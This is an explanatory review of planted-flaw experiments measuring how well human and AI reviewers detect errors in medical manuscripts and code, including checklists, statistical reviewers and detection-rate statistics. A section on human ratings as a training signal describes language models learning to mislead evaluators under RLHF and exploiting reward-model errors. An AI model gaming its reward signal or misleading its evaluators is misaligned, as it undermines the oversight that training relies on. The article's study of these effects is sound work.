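# How often human evaluators catch planted flaws, and which review protocols help

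## What a planted-flaw experiment measures

A planted-flaw experiment tests people who check work. Researchers deliberately put errors into a manuscript, a computer program or an X-ray image, give it to reviewers and count how many of the errors the reviewers report. Medical journals have tested their referees this way, and software engineers have tested their code inspectors. Companies that build AI systems also depend on human checkers, because people's ratings of a system's answers help train it. People in each of these fields worry that an unknown amount of bad work looks fine and gets through.

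A planted flaw is an error that experimenters insert, while a natural flaw is an unintentional error that was already in the work.

### Why experimenters plant flaws

Ordinary reviewing leaves no record of what the reviewers missed. If a referee lists four problems in a paper, an expert can judge which are real, but nobody can assess the problems the referee missed unless someone already knows what they are.

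In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested an AI checker they had built to find mistakes in published machine-learning papers. They examined 316 of its complaints, from 60 papers, and found that 263 (83%) were justified. To measure what share of a paper's mistakes the checker found, they needed a complete list of those mistakes, which no published paper has. So they made three copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written, planted six mistakes in every copy, and ran the checker on the copies. It found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes.

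Another way to get a known answer is to pick tasks that have an answer key. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a language model's answers to questions about long passages. Several readers without a time limit had already settled the right answers. The researchers also asked people to judge programs, which they could check with an average of 34 tests per problem. The errors in such a study are natural rather than planted, but much of the work that people review has no answer key. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that would extend to long, open-ended tasks, so they paid contractors to plant bugs in code.

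Software engineers have also used planted bugs to estimate the number of natural ones, a practice they call seeding. Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs, along with 30 natural bugs. If they found natural bugs at the same 75% rate, the program had about 40 of them, and about ten remain. The estimate is reliable only if planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find.

### Detection rates and false alarms

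The detection rate is the share of known flaws that a reviewer reports. A false alarm is a reported problem that is not real. A false acceptance occurs when a reviewer judges a wrong output to be right. Papers use the term "false positive rate" differently. Wen and colleagues use it for the frequency of false acceptance, whereas *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) uses it for false alarms.

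A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer could catch every flaw by objecting to everything. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave language models modules of chip-design code, one at a time, and asked whether each was correct. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, each accepted 1.8% of the buggy modules, but GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules while gpt-oss-120b rejected 15%.

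Psychologists usually explain this with signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* sets out in a short primer. An observer reports something when the evidence for it passes a threshold, called the decision criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more catches but also more false alarms. Suppose a reviewer rejects 52% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and the evidence for the two groups follows two bell curves of equal width. By becoming more suspicious, this reviewer could reach a detection rate of 80% without getting any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but would then reject about 31% of the right outputs. An instruction that only made reviewers more suspicious would therefore look like a success in any study that counted only catches.

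Some studies, such as Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), do not measure false alarms. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI review systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors and made 512 comments in all; the worst caught 30 and made 125. It is unknown how many of the 512 comments were justified. Zubeldia and colleagues addressed this problem by also giving their AI reviewers an unaltered copy of each paper. They still could not treat every complaint about the unaltered copy as false, because published papers have natural flaws (Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.7 per paper), so they had to judge the complaints one by one.

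### Listing flaws and judging the whole

Some studies ask reviewers to list the flaws in an item, and others ask them to judge whether it is right or wrong, or whether to accept or reject it. The same reviewer can perform quite differently on the two tasks.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, once reviewed a manuscript for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) without knowing that it was part of an experiment. She recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she told the journal the paper was probably beyond saving, named three fatal flaws and offered to write a fuller list on request, but the journal never asked for one. Her verdict was sound, yet she would score three at most on a count of planted errors. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same, in which case a low count partly reflects when busy people stopped writing. Stopping early cannot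 be the whole explanation for low counts, because Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, found in a trial at the same journal that reviewers who did not reject the test papers, and so had no such reason to stop early, reported fewer errors than reviewers who rejected them.

A reviewer can also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. Mahmud checked the explanations that AI reviewers gave when they rejected buggy code. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but identified the defect in only 41%. If a study scored only verdicts, the model would get credit for the full 74%.

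False alarms also need a different measure in each task. When reviewers give verdicts, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items they reject. When reviewers list problems, researchers can't calculate such a rate, because there is no limit to the number of mistaken complaints somebody could make about a paper. They usually report the share of complaints that are real instead, like Bianchi and colleagues' 83%. The remaining 17% is a share of the complaints made, so it is not comparable with a reviewer's rate of rejecting 17% of correct work.

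### Pooling several reviewers

Journals and software teams rarely rely on one reviewer, so it matters how much a second and third add. The usual formula comes from research on testing user interfaces. If an interface has *N* problems and one evaluator finds each of them with probability λ, then *i* evaluators working independently find, between them,

Found(*i*) = *N*(1 − (1 − λ)^*i*)

The term (1 − λ)^*i* is the chance that all *i* evaluators miss a given problem. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), Nielsen and Landauer fitted this curve to eleven studies, and it matched most of them closely.

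Suppose that each reviewer of a manuscript catches 29% of its planted flaws, which is about what reviewers managed before any training in Schroter and colleagues' study. The chance that three reviewers all miss a flaw is 0.71³, or 0.36, so together they should catch 64%. This assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that three of nine flaws are easy, with a 60% chance of detection each, and six are hard, with a 13% chance. Each reviewer still catches 29% on average, but three reviewers together now catch 94% of the easy flaws and only 34% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. The total is lower because the reviewers often find the same easy flaws. The gap between the two totals widens as more reviewers are added, then closes.

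| Reviewers | All flaws equally hard | Three easy flaws, six hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% |
| 5 | 82% | 66% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% |

Real problems vary in how easy they are to find. In one of Nielsen and Landauer's data sets, 15 test users of an office program revealed 145 problems, 76 of which came up with only one user. Litvak's AI reviewers together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information whose absence a careful reader should have noticed.

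The formula also assumes that reviewers are independent. Reviewers with the same training may well overlook the same flaws, in which case a third reviewer adds even less than the right-hand column suggests. Adding reviewers also increases false alarms as well as catches. Suppose three independent reviewers each reject 52% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If one objection is enough to reject an output, the group rejects 89% of the wrong outputs and 27% of the right ones.

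### What prevalence does to the result

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a flaw. When it changes, so does the amount of flawed work among the items a reviewer passes, even if the reviewer's behaviour stays the same.

If a reviewer accepts 90% of right outputs and 48% of wrong ones, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on how many were wrong to begin with. When 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer accepts 810 right outputs and 48 wrong ones, so 5.6% of the accepted set is wrong. When 500 are wrong, the reviewer accepts 450 right outputs and 240 wrong ones, so 35% of the accepted set is wrong. Many experimenters test reviewers on a half-and-half mixture, and they can report the same 48% false acceptance rate for both settings, even though the share of accepted work that is wrong differs about sixfold.

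Rejections, by contrast, become more reliable as prevalence rises. At 10% prevalence, the reviewer rejects 52 wrong outputs and 90 right ones, so most rejections are mistaken. At 50%, the reviewer rejects 260 wrong outputs and 50 right ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because at 10% prevalence this reviewer is right 86% of the time, while someone who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time.

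These calculations assume that reviewers behave the same way however common flaws are. In practice their behaviour may change, because people who rarely encounter flaws tend to miss a larger share of them.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planted flaws may differ from natural ones in how hard they are to catch and how often they occur, and reviewers may be more suspicious in an experiment than at work.

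Planted flaws can also differ from natural ones in *difficulty*, and they may be easier or harder to catch. Mahmud compared bugs that a program had made by changing a single operator in correct code with bugs that language models had made while writing code for the same 42 designs. AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 of the models' bugs but only 9 of 504 of the mechanical ones. Mahmud suggests this may be because a changed operator stands out in otherwise good code, while a model's bug sits in code generated to look right. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant subtle bugs and to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder to find and more severe than the natural bugs in the comparison set, but that set included only bugs that a person had already caught, which left out the unnoticed bugs that matter most. *Mycelium* (2026), a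 study of tests for false statements in AI output, concludes that performance on synthetic errors need not carry over to natural ones.

The *frequency* of flaws differs from that in ordinary papers because planting only one per manuscript would waste much of the reviewers' time. Each BMJ test paper had nine major errors and five minor ones. Zubeldia and colleagues divided each paper's twelve errors among three copies to keep closer to an ordinary paper. The share of flawed items is often artificial too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts laboratory searches, where half the images typically contain a target, with breast screening, where three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 known cases into a hospital's normal work and found that radiologists missed far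 more cancers at the lower rate.

Suspicion is harder to measure. A reviewer who knows about the experiment may expect errors and hunt for them, while a reviewer at work might give a colleague the benefit of the doubt. *The present and future of peer review*, an overview of research on the subject, warns that this difference in particular may make experiments unlike real conditions. Not telling reviewers about the experiment solves that problem but brings back Greenhalgh's, since people who think they are doing their normal job will do only as much as the job seems to need.

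These problems distort the detection rate more than they distort comparisons between methods. If two groups of reviewers search the same manuscript and only one has a checklist, the flaws are equally artificial for both. The comparison can still mislead if the method happens to suit the planted flaws, for example if the checklist names the errors the experimenters inserted.

### Human ratings as a training signal

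When reviewers judge the output of an AI system in training, their mistakes can also affect what the system produces next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces several outputs for the same request, and people rate or rank them. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimises only the score. If reviewers regularly accept some kind of wrong answer, the reward model will tend to score such answers highly, and training will make them more common. The reward model also adds errors of its own, and *What Broke &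 Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLHF, notes that a model in training can exploit them. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that has tests, developers can base the reward on that check instead of on human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats this as a complement to RLHF, because tasks that depend on taste or context still need human judgement.

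## Errors inserted into medical manuscripts

Medical journal editors usually send a submitted manuscript to a few other researchers, who point out its faults and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Smith (2006), who had edited the BMJ for 13 years, thought it perhaps extraordinary, in *Peer review*, that such an important job came with no formal training. Three large experiments, one at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and two at the BMJ, measured how many planted flaws reviewers report. In all three, the average reviewer reported between a quarter and about a third of the serious ones.

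### A fictitious migraine trial

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a manuscript about a fictitious clinical trial in which doctors gave patients with acute migraine either propranolol (a heart drug) or a placebo. The manuscript's conclusion was that propranolol eased the pain. The researchers put 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They received 203 reviews, 199 of which included a recommendation.

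| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Across all 199 reviewers, the detection rate was 34% for major errors and 23% for minor ones. 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusion, which is the main thing an editor needs to know. An editor might forgive a reviewer for missing some of the 23 errors, since a normal submission probably has far fewer.

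Baxt and colleagues tested whether editors could use a manuscript like this to grade their reviewers. The table suggests they could, since reviewers who would have published the paper noticed fewer than half as many errors as those who would have rejected it.

### Hidden names, signed reviews and welcome results

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) used planted flaws to compare two possible reforms. One was to hide the authors' names, so that reviewers would not be gentler on a paper from a famous author or university. The other was to make reviewers sign their reports, in the hope that they would take more care.

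The researchers took a paper that the BMJ was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Four groups covered every combination of knowing or not knowing the authors' identities and signing or not signing the report. A fifth group reviewed the paper in the journal's usual way, knowing the authors' identities and leaving their reports unsigned, and did not know that they were part of a study.

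On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 across the review conditions, and chance could explain the differences. Hiding the authors' names may have made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. Their odds of doing so were about half those of reviewers who saw the names, but the margin of error extended to no effect.

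People may look for errors harder in an experiment than they would at work. The fifth group helps test this because its reviewers did not know about the study. They did not differ significantly from reviewers who worked under the same conditions but did know. With only about 45 replies per group, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

An earlier trial had found that hiding authors' names improved reviews. Smith reports that two larger trials, one at the BMJ, found no improvement. Reviewers in these trials could identify the authors in a quarter to a third of cases, but leaving out those cases did not change the result. The BMJ adopted signed reviews on the ethical ground that people who make such important judgements should be accountable for them.

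Changing a paper's main finding, by contrast, did affect how many errors reviewers reported. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. The researchers wrote two versions of a manuscript, which contained the same errors and differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers reported more errors in the no-difference version, gave its methods lower marks and were less likely to recommend publishing it. Reviewers of the positive version either read it less closely because they welcomed the result, or noticed the errors and did not think them worth mentioning.

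### Training at the BMJ

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether a journal could train its reviewers to write better reviews. About 600 BMJ reviewers agreed to take part, just under half of those considered. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials about ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, disguised their origins, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study.

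All the reviewers first reviewed the same paper. One randomly chosen group then attended a one-day workshop on what BMJ editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received a self-study package based on the same materials, and the third group received no training. Reviewers were sent the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third paper about six months later.

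| | No training | Self-study package | One-day workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in second paper (of nine) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found in third paper (of nine) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Recommended rejecting second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

On the first paper, before any training, the three groups found similar numbers of errors. On the second, the untrained reviewers caught 24% of the major errors, compared with 35% for the self-study group and 33% for the workshop group.

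Schroter and colleagues called the improvement slight, judging it by a separate 1-to-5 score for the general quality of a review. They had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.4 would matter to editors, and the self-study group scored only 0.29 higher than the untrained group. The gain in errors found looks more substantial, because one extra major error per review is nearly 50% more than the untrained group found. Trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

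By the third paper, the advantage had shrunk to 0.66 errors for self-study and 0.47 for the workshop. It was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's score on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, says that training brought no significant improvement, which leaves out the clear difference on the second paper.

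The trained reviewers also may not have forgotten what they had learned. They found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more. The third paper's errors may have been easier to spot, or the untrained reviewers may have been catching up through practice. Dropouts further complicate the comparison, because the later papers went to a better set of reviewers than the first. Reviewers who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who stayed.

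Training did not make reviewers noticeably slower. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviews took an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 without, but times varied so much between reviewers that the eight-minute difference means little. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on either of the others, but found more errors in it than in the second.

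Training affected reviewers' recommendations for longer than it affected their error counts. On the third paper, 91% of the self-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Every test paper deserved rejection, so the self-study group was right more often, but a course that only made reviewers harsher would have produced the same result.

A longer course might do more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, though people who choose such training may differ in other ways. Smith, a co-author of the trial, noted that most participants were long-time reviewers and thought that younger reviewers might be easier to teach. There is little other evidence. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, examined studies of reviewer training up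 to April 2022 and had little confidence in most of the evidence, because most studies involved too few reviewers and left out important information.

### Which errors reviewers noticed

In their 2008 paper, Schroter and colleagues examined which errors reviewers in the same trial had caught. Across all three groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). They did worse on the minor errors. Houghton gives the averages as 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, with between 418 and 522 people reviewing each paper.

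In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups should be alike in everything except the treatment. If the assignment method favours one group, a difference in outcomes may have nothing to do with the treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed out this error, which is probably one of the first things that anyone who knows about trials looks for.

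Reviewers were more likely to miss errors that concerned the context of the study. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), citing the BMJ trial in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, report that reviewers also missed problems in tables and figures. An editor who sent one of these papers to three reviewers would therefore often have received the same complaint about randomisation from two of them and no mention of several other major errors.

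### Did reviewers stop once they had enough?

Smith took the BMJ's experiments as evidence that peer review is poor at detecting even gross defects. Trisha Greenhalgh, reviewing the paper with eight planted weaknesses in Godlee, Gale and Martyn's trial, named three fatal flaws and offered to list more. If her three flaws were among the eight, she did better than the typical reviewer, who found two, but she would still be counted as missing five.

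She also objects that the BMJ's staff treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors, when she sees it as a scholarly task of interpretation and judgement. On that view, the fair test is whether reviewers gave the right recommendation, and they did much better on that test. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment, 59% of reviewers recommended rejection. On the first paper in the BMJ training trial, 70% of the reviewers who went on to do another review recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out.

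Using several reviewers would make a recommendation to reject more likely. With three independent reviewers, there would have been only a 7% chance that none recommended rejecting the migraine paper. The economist Kevin Boudreau similarly argues that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable papers than at ranking the rest.

The objection that reviewers stop listing errors once they decide to reject a paper is much weaker for those who did not recommend rejection. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment, these were 82 people, or 41% of those who gave a recommendation. Reviewers who ask for a revision have good reason to list every error they find, because the authors need to know what to fix. Yet those who recommended revision found only 30% of the major errors, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%, fewer than two of the ten.

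It is harder to tell how many errors the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed but did not report. They reported the most errors, but this does not show that they reported everything they noticed, since finding errors also leads people to reject a paper. If all 117 of them had noticed all ten major errors, the average detection rate would rise from 34% to 70%. The true rate must lie between the two, and is probably well below 70% because some of these reviewers must have missed something.

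The figures on biased randomisation also suggest that selective reporting does not fully explain the low detection rates. Biased randomisation undermines the whole comparison between treatments, so even a reviewer who names only the worst flaws should mention it. In each of the three papers, however, fewer than 40% of the BMJ reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it.

The reviewers' recommendations are less reassuring than they look, because none of the three experiments included a sound version of the paper to show how often reviewers reject good work. Smith reports that reviewers agree on whether to publish a paper only slightly more often than chance would predict, so some rejections may not reflect good judgement.

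Even when reviewers are right to recommend rejection, a short list of flaws can leave others uncorrected. Authors often submit a rejected manuscript to another journal, and if reviewers told them about only three of its flaws, they may correct only those three.

Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection, but thought this would have affected the three groups about equally. That seems doubtful, because the trained reviewers recommended rejection more often. If reviewers did stop early, more of the trained ones would have done so, and the trial would have understated how much training helped them notice errors.

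Other features of the trial could have raised or lowered the scores. The reviewers were unpaid, and the researchers suspected that some made less effort because the exercise was artificial. A few reviewers searched the literature and found the original articles. Some of these reviewers assumed that a published paper must be good, while others guessed that someone had corrupted the paper, so they looked harder.

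### Readers of the STAR-heart paper

Cole and colleagues instead studied flaws already present in a published report. Their readers did not have to make a recommendation. The report described STAR-heart, a study of stem cell treatment for chronic heart failure that compared 191 treated patients with 200 others. Members of Cole's team had already criticised the report publicly, and the journal had re-examined it and let it stand.

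The researchers counted only discrepancies, which they defined as statements that cannot both be true, and found 39 in the report. For instance, the report gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the total. One measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the report gave the change as −29.3. The report also appeared to record check-ups for patients who had already died or dropped out of contact. Cole and colleagues say that the effect of discrepancies on a paper's overall reliability is unproven.

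The team recruited 260 people at conferences and workplaces in seven countries and asked them to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies, with no time limit. The readers made 474 of 10,140 possible detections (260 readers times 39 discrepancies), or 4.7%, and 62% of readers found none. The scoring was generous, because a reader who gave several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type in it.

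An editorial described in NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites this result and the BMJ training trial as evidence that peer review has questionable value. But the STAR-heart readers were not acting as peer reviewers. Half were medical students, and the median age was 23. Those who recorded their time spent a median of 20 minutes, whereas the BMJ reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper. Experience and time do not seem to explain the whole gap, however, because readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

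The type of flaw probably matters more. A reviewer can notice biased randomisation by reading the methods section, but finding an impossible percentage requires recalculating it, which few people do unless they already suspect the numbers. The number of flaws also affects the comparison. The STAR-heart readers each found an average of 1.8 out of 39 discrepancies, while BMJ reviewers reported a slightly higher two or three errors, but out of only eight or nine. A few very successful readers, one of whom found 26, raised the STAR-heart average considerably.

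These results weaken the explanation that detection rates are low because reviewers stop once they have enough reason to reject a paper. The readers were not deciding whether to accept a paper, and the researchers had asked them to list errors. Some may have given up early out of boredom, but most had found nothing when they stopped.

Many readers also had not done what the researchers asked. When asked later what they had been looking for, only 30% described searching for discrepancies in both of the report's first two tables. Others had compared the two groups of patients or thought about what the results might mean, which is how people normally read a paper. Readers who spent longer tended to find more discrepancies, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

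Having 260 readers did not make up for what each one missed, because some discrepancies were much harder to notice than others. Eighteen percent of readers noticed the most conspicuous one, a difference between the two groups' heart function at the start of the study. Nobody noticed that the report's figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a scale of heart failure severity that has no negative values. If each reader had had the same 4.7% chance of noticing each discrepancy, the group would almost certainly have found them all. The readers did find two discrepancies that the researchers had missed in their own long analysis. Cole and colleagues argue that journals should give readers a place to pool what they find.

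Readers reacted strongly once the researchers pointed out the problems. The researchers gave them copies of the tables and figures with the discrepancies marked and asked whether the study's conclusions were correct. About two-thirds answered, and only 22% of those said yes. Asked what should happen to the paper, a third of those who replied wanted the journal to retract it, while 6.5% would have left it as it was.

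## Checklists and statistical reviewers at medical journals

Most of the STAR-heart readers did not search the tables the way the researchers had asked. A checklist addresses that problem by directing reviewers to specific points, one after another. Medical journals have tried both checklists and adding a reviewer with a particular skill, usually a statistician.

Studies of checklists and statistical reviewers have used three outcomes. Some had editors rate each review, usually from 1 to 5. Others had assessors score how completely and clearly the revised paper described the research. One compared the reviewers' complaints with a reference list of the manuscript's deficiencies, and only that outcome comes close to a detection rate. An editor may give a high rating to a thoughtful review that misses a fatal flaw, and a paper improves only if its authors act on what the reviewers found. Nearly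 all of these studies used real submissions, so the flaws were not planted.

### What CONSORT asks for

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists what a report of a randomised trial should include. The first version appeared in 1996 and the latest in 2025. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

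One item concerns allocation concealment. A doctor who can find out in advance which treatment the next patient will get might hold back a frail patient until a different treatment comes up. Sealed, numbered envelopes can prevent this, as can a central office that reveals each assignment only after the patient has joined. For this item, authors should explain what they did, and a reviewer can check for the explanation in a minute or two without knowing anything about the disease.

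Many journals endorse the CONSORT reporting guidelines, but authors often leave items out. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026) cites an analysis in which 463 abstracts from five leading journals followed the guidelines on 67% of points overall.

### Adding a statistician

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested checklists and statistical reviewers at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. The researchers randomly divided 129 manuscripts into four groups. Two clinical reviewers read every manuscript. The first group had only this usual review, the second also had a statistical reviewer, the third had clinical reviewers who were sent a reporting checklist, and the fourth had both the statistician and the checklist. Two assessors who did not know which group a paper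 was in scored it before and after review on 36 items, each worth 1 to 5 points. The analysis covered 115 papers, because revisions of the other 14 missed the deadline.

Papers started with an average score of 84.5 out of 180. The two groups without a statistician gained 4.5 and 4.7 points, and the two with one gained 9.1 and 11.3. Cobo and colleagues estimated that the statistician added 5.5 points and the checklist added 0.9, though the checklist's effect could be due to chance. Their 95% confidence interval for the statistician's effect, 4.3 to 6.7, looks too narrow. The gains had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so with 115 papers the interval should run from about 3 to 8. This wider interval still supports a benefit from the statistician. The checklist's interval widens to about −1 to 3, so it could also have a modest benefit.

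The statistician was also a third reviewer, so the trial can't separate the effect of statistical expertise from that of an additional reviewer. Some of the largest gains were in the description of quantitative methods and study design, which suggests that expertise mattered.

The test of the checklist was weaker because the journal only enclosed it with a letter and never asked whether reviewers had used it. The letter suggested several lists, including CONSORT, which rarely applied because only three of the 115 papers reported randomised trials.

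### Reminders and dedicated checkers

In a later trial at the same journal, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues randomly assigned 92 papers to the usual reviews alone or to an additional review by a senior statistician. He checked each paper against the guideline for its type of study, most often STROBE, a counterpart of CONSORT for studies in which researchers observe people without assigning treatments. He spent an average of 28 minutes reading each paper and 41 minutes writing, and made 13 or 14 requests, such as giving the dates of data collection or explaining the choice of sample size.

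Assessors rated the overall quality of each paper from 1 to 5. Papers with the additional review improved by 0.25 points more than the others, but the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.54, and the researchers had hoped for 0.40. In a secondary comparison, 43% of papers improved with the additional review and 20% improved without it.

These scores understate what the statistician noticed, because authors followed his requests less fully than those of the ordinary reviewers, and some requests came too late to help much. For example, if nobody calculated a sample size before the study, the authors can only admit that.

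Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested a much cheaper measure in two randomised trials. Journals emailed reviewers a short description of the ten most important and poorly reported items in a reporting guideline and asked them to check each one. The first trial analysed 243 published reports of trial results from seven journals. The papers adequately covered 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they did not. The second trial analysed 178 published trial plans, using items from a similar guideline for such plans, and the figures were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it.

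Reviewers may have ignored the email because they are unpaid and already busy. They may also have pointed out the missing items without changing what the authors did. The trials rule out a large improvement in the published papers, but they don't show whether reviewers detected more problems.

Speich and colleagues recommend that journals hire specialists to check reporting, and say that two randomised trials found this strongly improved reporting. One is the 2011 trial at *Medicina Clínica*, whose main result was uncertain. In the other, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a CONSORT expert checked eight core items in manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open* and sent the authors specific requests. Only 18 manuscripts, nine in each group, reached the revision stage.

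### Beginners with an online checklist

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, measured what reviewers found. They collected the original manuscripts of 119 randomised trials later published in 24 medical journals, and the reviews the journals had received. They then recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a trial manuscript.

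Each beginner took an online training module and checked one manuscript with a tool that broke eight CONSORT topics into specific yes-or-no questions. The tool also included an instruction to compare the trial's main outcome in the manuscript with the one in its public registration, because authors who switch outcomes can choose whichever result looks best. The researchers asked the beginners to take no more than 30 minutes.

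Pairs of experts in systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from all the trials on a question, produced the reference list. They marked a CONSORT topic as deficient only if the gap would seriously hinder such a review. They checked nine topics in each manuscript, 1,071 in total, and found 421 deficient.

| | Deficiencies found by beginners with tool | Deficiencies found by journals' reviewers | False alarms by beginners with tool | False alarms by journals' reviewers |
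|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight CONSORT topics | 86% | 20% | 39% | 23% |
| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| Allocation concealment | 82% | 8% | 28% | 12% |
| Patients' progress through the trial | 92% | 18% | 79% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 10% | 92% | 25% |
| Switched main outcome | 61% | 11% | 23% | 2% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of adequate topics that reviewers flagged. Across all nine topics, the journals' reviewers flagged 19% of the deficient ones and 20% of the adequate ones, so their flags did not help an editor tell the two apart. They classified an average of 5.03 of the nine topics correctly per manuscript, while the beginners averaged 6.39. Marking every topic as adequate would have scored 5.46.

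Greater suspicion alone cannot explain the beginners' higher detection rate. If the journals' reviewers had complained four times as often without getting any better at telling adequate topics from deficient ones, they would have flagged about 80% of the adequate topics, whereas the beginners flagged 37%. The benefit varied by topic. For harms, the beginners flagged 113 of the 119 manuscripts, hardly better than flagging them all. They did best on trial registration, where they only had to check whether the manuscript gave a registration number. On average, the tool's reports listed three real deficiencies and two false alarms. Some false alarms were probably reasonable requests for detail that the experts did not consider essential.

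The comparison was not randomised and favoured the beginners, who had training, prompts and a single task. The journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper and did not know that their comments would be compared with a list. Like Greenhalgh, they may have noticed problems that they did not write down. They did have the advantage of numbers, because Chauvin and colleagues compared the combined comments of an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript with those of one beginner.

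*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (Moher and Altman, 2015) cites another study that also found a low rate for ordinary reviewing, with reviewers identifying only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials. It is unclear how much of the beginners' success came from the tool and how much from having nothing else to do. The failure of the email reminders suggests that a list alone may achieve little when it is one more task for a busy reviewer.

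### Missing information and wrong conclusions

Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to them. Litvak edited one psychology paper to remove the details of its pre-registration (a public plan made before the study) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. None of the AI reviewers pointed out the omissions. A checklist makes such a gap obvious by requiring the reviewer to answer whether the paper mentions a pre-registered plan.

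A paper can include every item on a reporting checklist and still reach a wrong conclusion. If the report of the fictitious migraine trial had described its randomisation, blinding and patient numbers in full, its conclusion would still have been unsupported, and a reviewer could have ticked every box and missed the error. Adding the question "Do the results support the conclusion?" would remind reviewers to consider this, but they would need to work out the answer themselves, which most reviewers of the migraine report failed to do.

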